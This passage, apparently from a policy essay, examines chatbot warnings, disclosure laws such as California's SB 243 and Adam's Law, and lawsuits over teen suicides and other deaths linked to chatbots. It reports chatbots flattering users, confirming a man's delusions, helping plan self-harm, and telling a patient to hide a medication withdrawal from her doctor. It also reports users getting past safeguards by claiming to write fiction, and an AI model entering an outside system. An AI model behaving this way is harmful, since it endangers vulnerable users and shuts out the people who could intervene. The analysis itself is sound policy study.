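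The two gaps make each other worse. If the state is right that the Hugging Face break-in was not a critical safety incident, on Winshell's account an employee who had reported the message board in June might have had no protection under SB 53. The company had no duty to report it either. Extending the protection to anyone at a frontier developer who reports that a model has entered an outside system would put almost no burden on companies with nothing to hide.

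## Chatbots, on-screen warnings and the choice between warning and redesign

A chatbot company can warn its users more easily than Fabergé or Buckeye Gas could. The warning appears on a screen the user is already reading, without being printed. The company can also repeat the warning, reword it for one person and see what that person does next. Families and state governments are still suing chatbot makers for saying too little about the dangers, and several laws now require particular notices.

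### The warnings that plaintiffs say were missing

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued. According to Darrow, a legal data company, she alleged that Character.AI should have warned users or their parents about foreseeable risks to minors, who might come to treat a chatbot as a real confidant or lover. Character.AI responded that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that its app was not a product.

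In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app is a product where a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction is hard to apply to warnings. A missing age check clearly concerns the app itself, but a warning that a character may encourage despair is partly about what the character says. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether Character.AI owed a warning.

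Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI makes two failure-to-warn claims, one in strict liability and one in negligence, and two design-defect claims. According to a law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, the missing warnings would have told teenagers and parents about psychological dependency and harmful replies.

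OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, which is highly critical of the company, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT under the age of 18 without a parent's consent. It also said that he had got round its safeguards by claiming he was writing a character for a story, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times. No verdict in the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

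The hundred referrals may hurt OpenAI's defence as much as they help it. Buckeye could not know whether anybody at Tysons Corner had read the warnings on its cylinders. But *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence. If both that claim and the referral count are right, the company had evidence long before the hundredth referral that Adam was not heeding the referrals.

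His parents would have been more likely to act. Maria Raine said in September 2026 that "so many of us parents did not understand the dangers back then" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). For a parent like her, the heeding presumption seems reasonable.

A suit filed in October 2026 concerns a more specific warning. Twenty-three days before he died, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, asked ChatGPT about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His parents say OpenAI should have told them. Such a warning would be about their son rather than the product in general, and OpenAI could give it only by monitoring his conversations.

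Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. No on-screen warning could have reached her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue, and that a state court had combined the suit over his mother's death with a dozen others against OpenAI.

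State governments have used a different kind of law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. Because the trade practices law covers unfairness as well as deception, Florida may not have to identify a particular disclosure that OpenAI left out. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for young people without adequately disclosing that it could reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage unhealthy relationships. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. No judgment in any of the nine suits was publicly known by early December.

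If the eight states prove that OpenAI's advertising was misleading, they could win without showing that a warning would have changed how anyone used the chatbot. But OpenAI could fix this by advertising more modestly, without changing the chatbot. This may be why the states also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026).

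### From reminders to time limits

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. Both mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. In California, a company must do so if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them regardless and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

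Earlier versions of SB 243 were tougher, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). They would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines. They would also have required regular independent audits. Legislators removed both requirements. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that Governor Newsom signed the weaker bill and, hours later, vetoed one that would have kept chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations.

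Here disclosure seems to have replaced regulation, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn it can. But SB 243, unlike the cigarette law of 1965, says that its duties add to a company's other legal duties rather than replace them. The stricter rules also came within a year, when Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. OpenAI publicly supported the law, which is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

| | New York | California's SB 243 | Adam's Law |
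|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users who might be misled, and known minors | Children, periodically in long sessions |
| Response to suicidal messages | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services | Referral, and further steps if the threat is credible and imminent |
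| Time limit | None | None | For children, one hour at a stretch and two a day unless a parent changes it |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. Under the new rules, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), a company must find out how old its users are or protect them all as children. By default, a child's chatbot will generally not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop it from flattering a child excessively, claiming to have feelings or discouraging breaks. Independent audits of child safety start by 2029. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that another of the September laws bans the sale of toys with built-in chatbots for four years.

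SB 243 probably would not have helped Adam. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, so he would have seen at most about one break reminder a day. Neither of the main notices mentions dependency, the danger his parents say they were never told about. The law does require companies to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but a parent could learn little from that.

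### Telling people what they already know

Two large experiments published in 2026 tested the plainest of these notices, and neither found that it did anything.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 adults discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". The third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

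The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot a little less. On moral trust, the average person who saw the third banner scored below about 57 per cent of those who saw no label. But people who saw the stronger banners felt about as sure that they had been in the right as those who saw no label, and were no more inclined to apologise or make amends. These warnings therefore failed late in Wogalter's sequence, after people had noticed and apparently believed them.

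The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The strongest warning reduced people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. The cigarette trial showed that small effects can be worth having when the harm is death, but participants in the chatbot experiment were discussing quarrels, and the study did not measure what they did afterwards.

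Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a notice that roughly halved a chatbot's influence on users' opinions. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions to argue for the policy and hide that it was doing so.

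The plain label failed because it gave people no new information. Nearly 98 per cent of those who saw it remembered it, but 98 or 99 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Yet SB 243 requires this kind of notice, and the European Union's AI Act has required it since 2 August 2026.

On a companion app, the equivalent of the successful notice might be "We designed this character to keep you talking". Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes one of the researchers saying these products "are designed to promote engagement". Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on lonely users. The persuasion experiment also lasted only one conversation, and its authors expect that people might get used to the disclosure.

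### Whether reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in February 2026 that reminders may harm the people legislators most want to protect. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. People who form attachments to chatbots already know that the chatbots are not human. Many confide in them because a machine will not tease them or tell the whole school, and confiding strengthens the attachment. A reminder might therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to prevent.

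A reminder that the chatbot isn't a person might also make an isolated user feel worse, if the chatbot seems to be their only support. In the most extreme case, the two researchers fear, a user may want to leave this world to join the chatbot. They report that one young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in a final message.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and they call for research on when to show reminders and when to pause them. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is slightly reassuring, since the plain banner did not change how much people felt understood or cared for. But the participants were ordinary adults in a single short chat, and the concern is about isolated people who have been talking to the same character for months. A fixed timer suits these people poorly, because it may trigger a reminder in the middle of a crisis. Software that can recognise a suicidal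 message could at least delay the reminder and show a helpline number first.

### Disclaimers about mistakes

Another common notice says that the chatbot may be wrong, but there is less evidence on these disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages of advice on finance, health and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. Moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most effective version, so the question was probably measuring something else. A few participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest about its limits and so more trustworthy, which is worth testing on a larger sample.

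The evidence for changing the answer itself is better. In a controlled experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Adding an explanation made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. A source gives the reader something to check. A general disclaimer has the same weakness as a Proposition 65 sign, because it applies equally to every answer and so cannot help anyone pick out the wrong one.

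AI models have largely stopped giving medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and early 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

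The fall is real but easy to overstate. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. They also tested the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any notice an app displays around the chat. In the image tests, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, but this doesn't show that companies dropped disclaimers because accuracy had improved, since newer models are both more accurate and more direct. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest, at 2.5 per cent, in answers to questions about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal.

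Bringing the disclaimers back would cost the companies almost nothing, but it would take up users' time. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If each of them spent two seconds a week reading a disclaimer, at $20 an hour, the time would be worth about $173 million a year. At $10 million a life, the disclaimers would have to prevent about 17 deaths a year to justify that time. That is only one death for every 17 million users, so the disclaimers could well be worth it if people heeded them even occasionally. If people have learned to skip them, they would take up no time and prevent no deaths.

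### When a warning does not excuse the design

American courts once gave sellers more protection for providing a warning. Under a 1965 comment in the second *Restatement*, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product was not defective if it was safe for people who followed the warning. A manufacturer could read this as permission to sell a dangerous machine as long as it had a good warning label.

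Massachusetts' highest court rejected that idea in *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), after the compacting blade of a garbage truck caught a worker's foot. The court held that a warning is one factor in judging whether a manufacturer was careful, but not a complete defence. If a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by warning of the danger.

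The third *Restatement* adopted the same principle in comment l to section 2. A company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will usually be enough. In the comment's example, a worker loses his balance on the step of a moving garbage truck. The truck carries a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away from the blade, but a falling worker cannot follow it, so the truck may need a guard.

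Someone in a suicidal crisis is in a similar position. The warning depends on calm judgment when the person may be least capable of it, and the product may undermine the warning at the same time. A banner can display a helpline number while the chatbot, in the words the Raines attribute to it, asks Adam to make their conversation the first place where anyone really sees him.

Comment l does not bind the California courts, which have their own test for defective designs. Under one branch of this test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Safer alternatives also matter under the test, and the families say OpenAI already had one. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say the company blocked requests for copyrighted material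 but did not use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, make the same comparison in a suit filed in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from her seizure medicine over 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. They say OpenAI's published rules for its models let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the rule on copyright. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

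The comparison shows that OpenAI can impose a firm rule, but song lyrics are much easier to recognise than despair. Adam reportedly told ChatGPT that he was inventing a character, and novelists truthfully say the same. A jury would have to decide how much better OpenAI could have done without refusing many harmless requests.

### A notice and a redesign compared

For a distressed teenager, the main options look roughly like this.

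| Measure | Main cost | Whom it reaches | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | Users' time | Anyone who keeps chatting | None detected in adults, possibly harmful to isolated users |
| Referral to a helpline | Detecting the danger | Users whose messages look suicidal | Unknown, and Adam reportedly saw over 100 |
| Two-hour daily limit | Lost use | Users the company identifies as children | Would have halved Adam's time, unless he went elsewhere |
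| Model that neither flatters nor helps plan self-harm | Training, and mistaken refusals | Every conversation in which it recognises the danger | Removes the harmful reply, though users can sometimes get round it |
| Alert to a parent | Staff, privacy and false alarms | Children whose parents the company can contact | Informs somebody who can step in |

No experiment has compared these measures for people at risk of suicide. The nearest evidence is from the work on quarrels. Earlier studies cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a relationship after talking to a flattering chatbot than after talking to one that did not flatter. Labelling the flattering chatbot did not reliably undo this effect. Changing the chatbot therefore looks more promising than labelling it, although this compares results from separate studies.

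Redesign also doesn't depend on users heeding it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026, the change reached everyone who used the model there, including people who would have ignored any notice. Redesign may even cost less than warnings. Employing 100 specialists at $500,000 each to work on safeguards would cost $50 million a year, and they would have to prevent five deaths a year to justify it. The health disclaimers would have to prevent more than three times as many to justify the time people spend reading them, though the estimate for safeguards leaves out the value of any good answers the safeguards block.

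False alarms are the harder problem, especially when the response is to tell a parent. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million teenage users, and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given month. A detector finds 800 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other users, which makes about 125 false alarms for every correct one. Showing everyone flagged a helpline number does little harm, but writing to 100,000 families by mistake could do a lot, particularly where a teenager was talking about violence at home or about being gay. If trained staff spent 15 minutes on each case at $50 an hour, checking them all would cost about $1.3 million a month, which a large company can afford. But the staff would have to read children's private conversations, and some children would stop confiding in the chatbot once they knew.

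### The companies' case

Companies have good reasons to prefer notices. A notice leaves the product intact for adults who are writing a crime novel, or who want company late at night and know they are talking to a chatbot. A refusal takes something away from these people to protect others, and some people who are refused may turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* from Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS, 2026) lists "user choice and autonomy" among its principles for chatbot laws, though it also recommends regulating design features rather than content. When California's 2026 package passed, industry groups such as TechNet argued that legislators should strengthen parental controls under existing laws instead of adding new ones.

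This argument is strongest when an adult asks for information. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects should get an answer, with its sources. The argument is much weaker for what the Wans describe, because a chatbot that helps a patient hide a dangerous plan from her doctor makes it harder for her to choose well. It hardly applies to a 15-year-old, whose parents would normally make some of the choices.

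The companies also have a constitutional argument, which remains unresolved because *Garcia* ended in a settlement. AEI observed that the case might have decided how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output from injury claims. If courts follow Judge Conway, time limits and age checks are fairly safe from this argument because they regulate the app. The restrictions in Adam's Law on flattery and on claims to have feelings are easier to attack as rules about expression, but they come closest to the behaviour the families complain about.

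Mandatory notices face a similar difficulty. The notice "This chatbot is AI" should easily pass the legal test that California's cancer warnings failed, because it is purely factual and uncontroversial, but it had no measurable effect in either experiment. A company could dispute a warning that its product damages relationships or was built to keep lonely people talking, and a court might agree that the state cannot force the company to display it.
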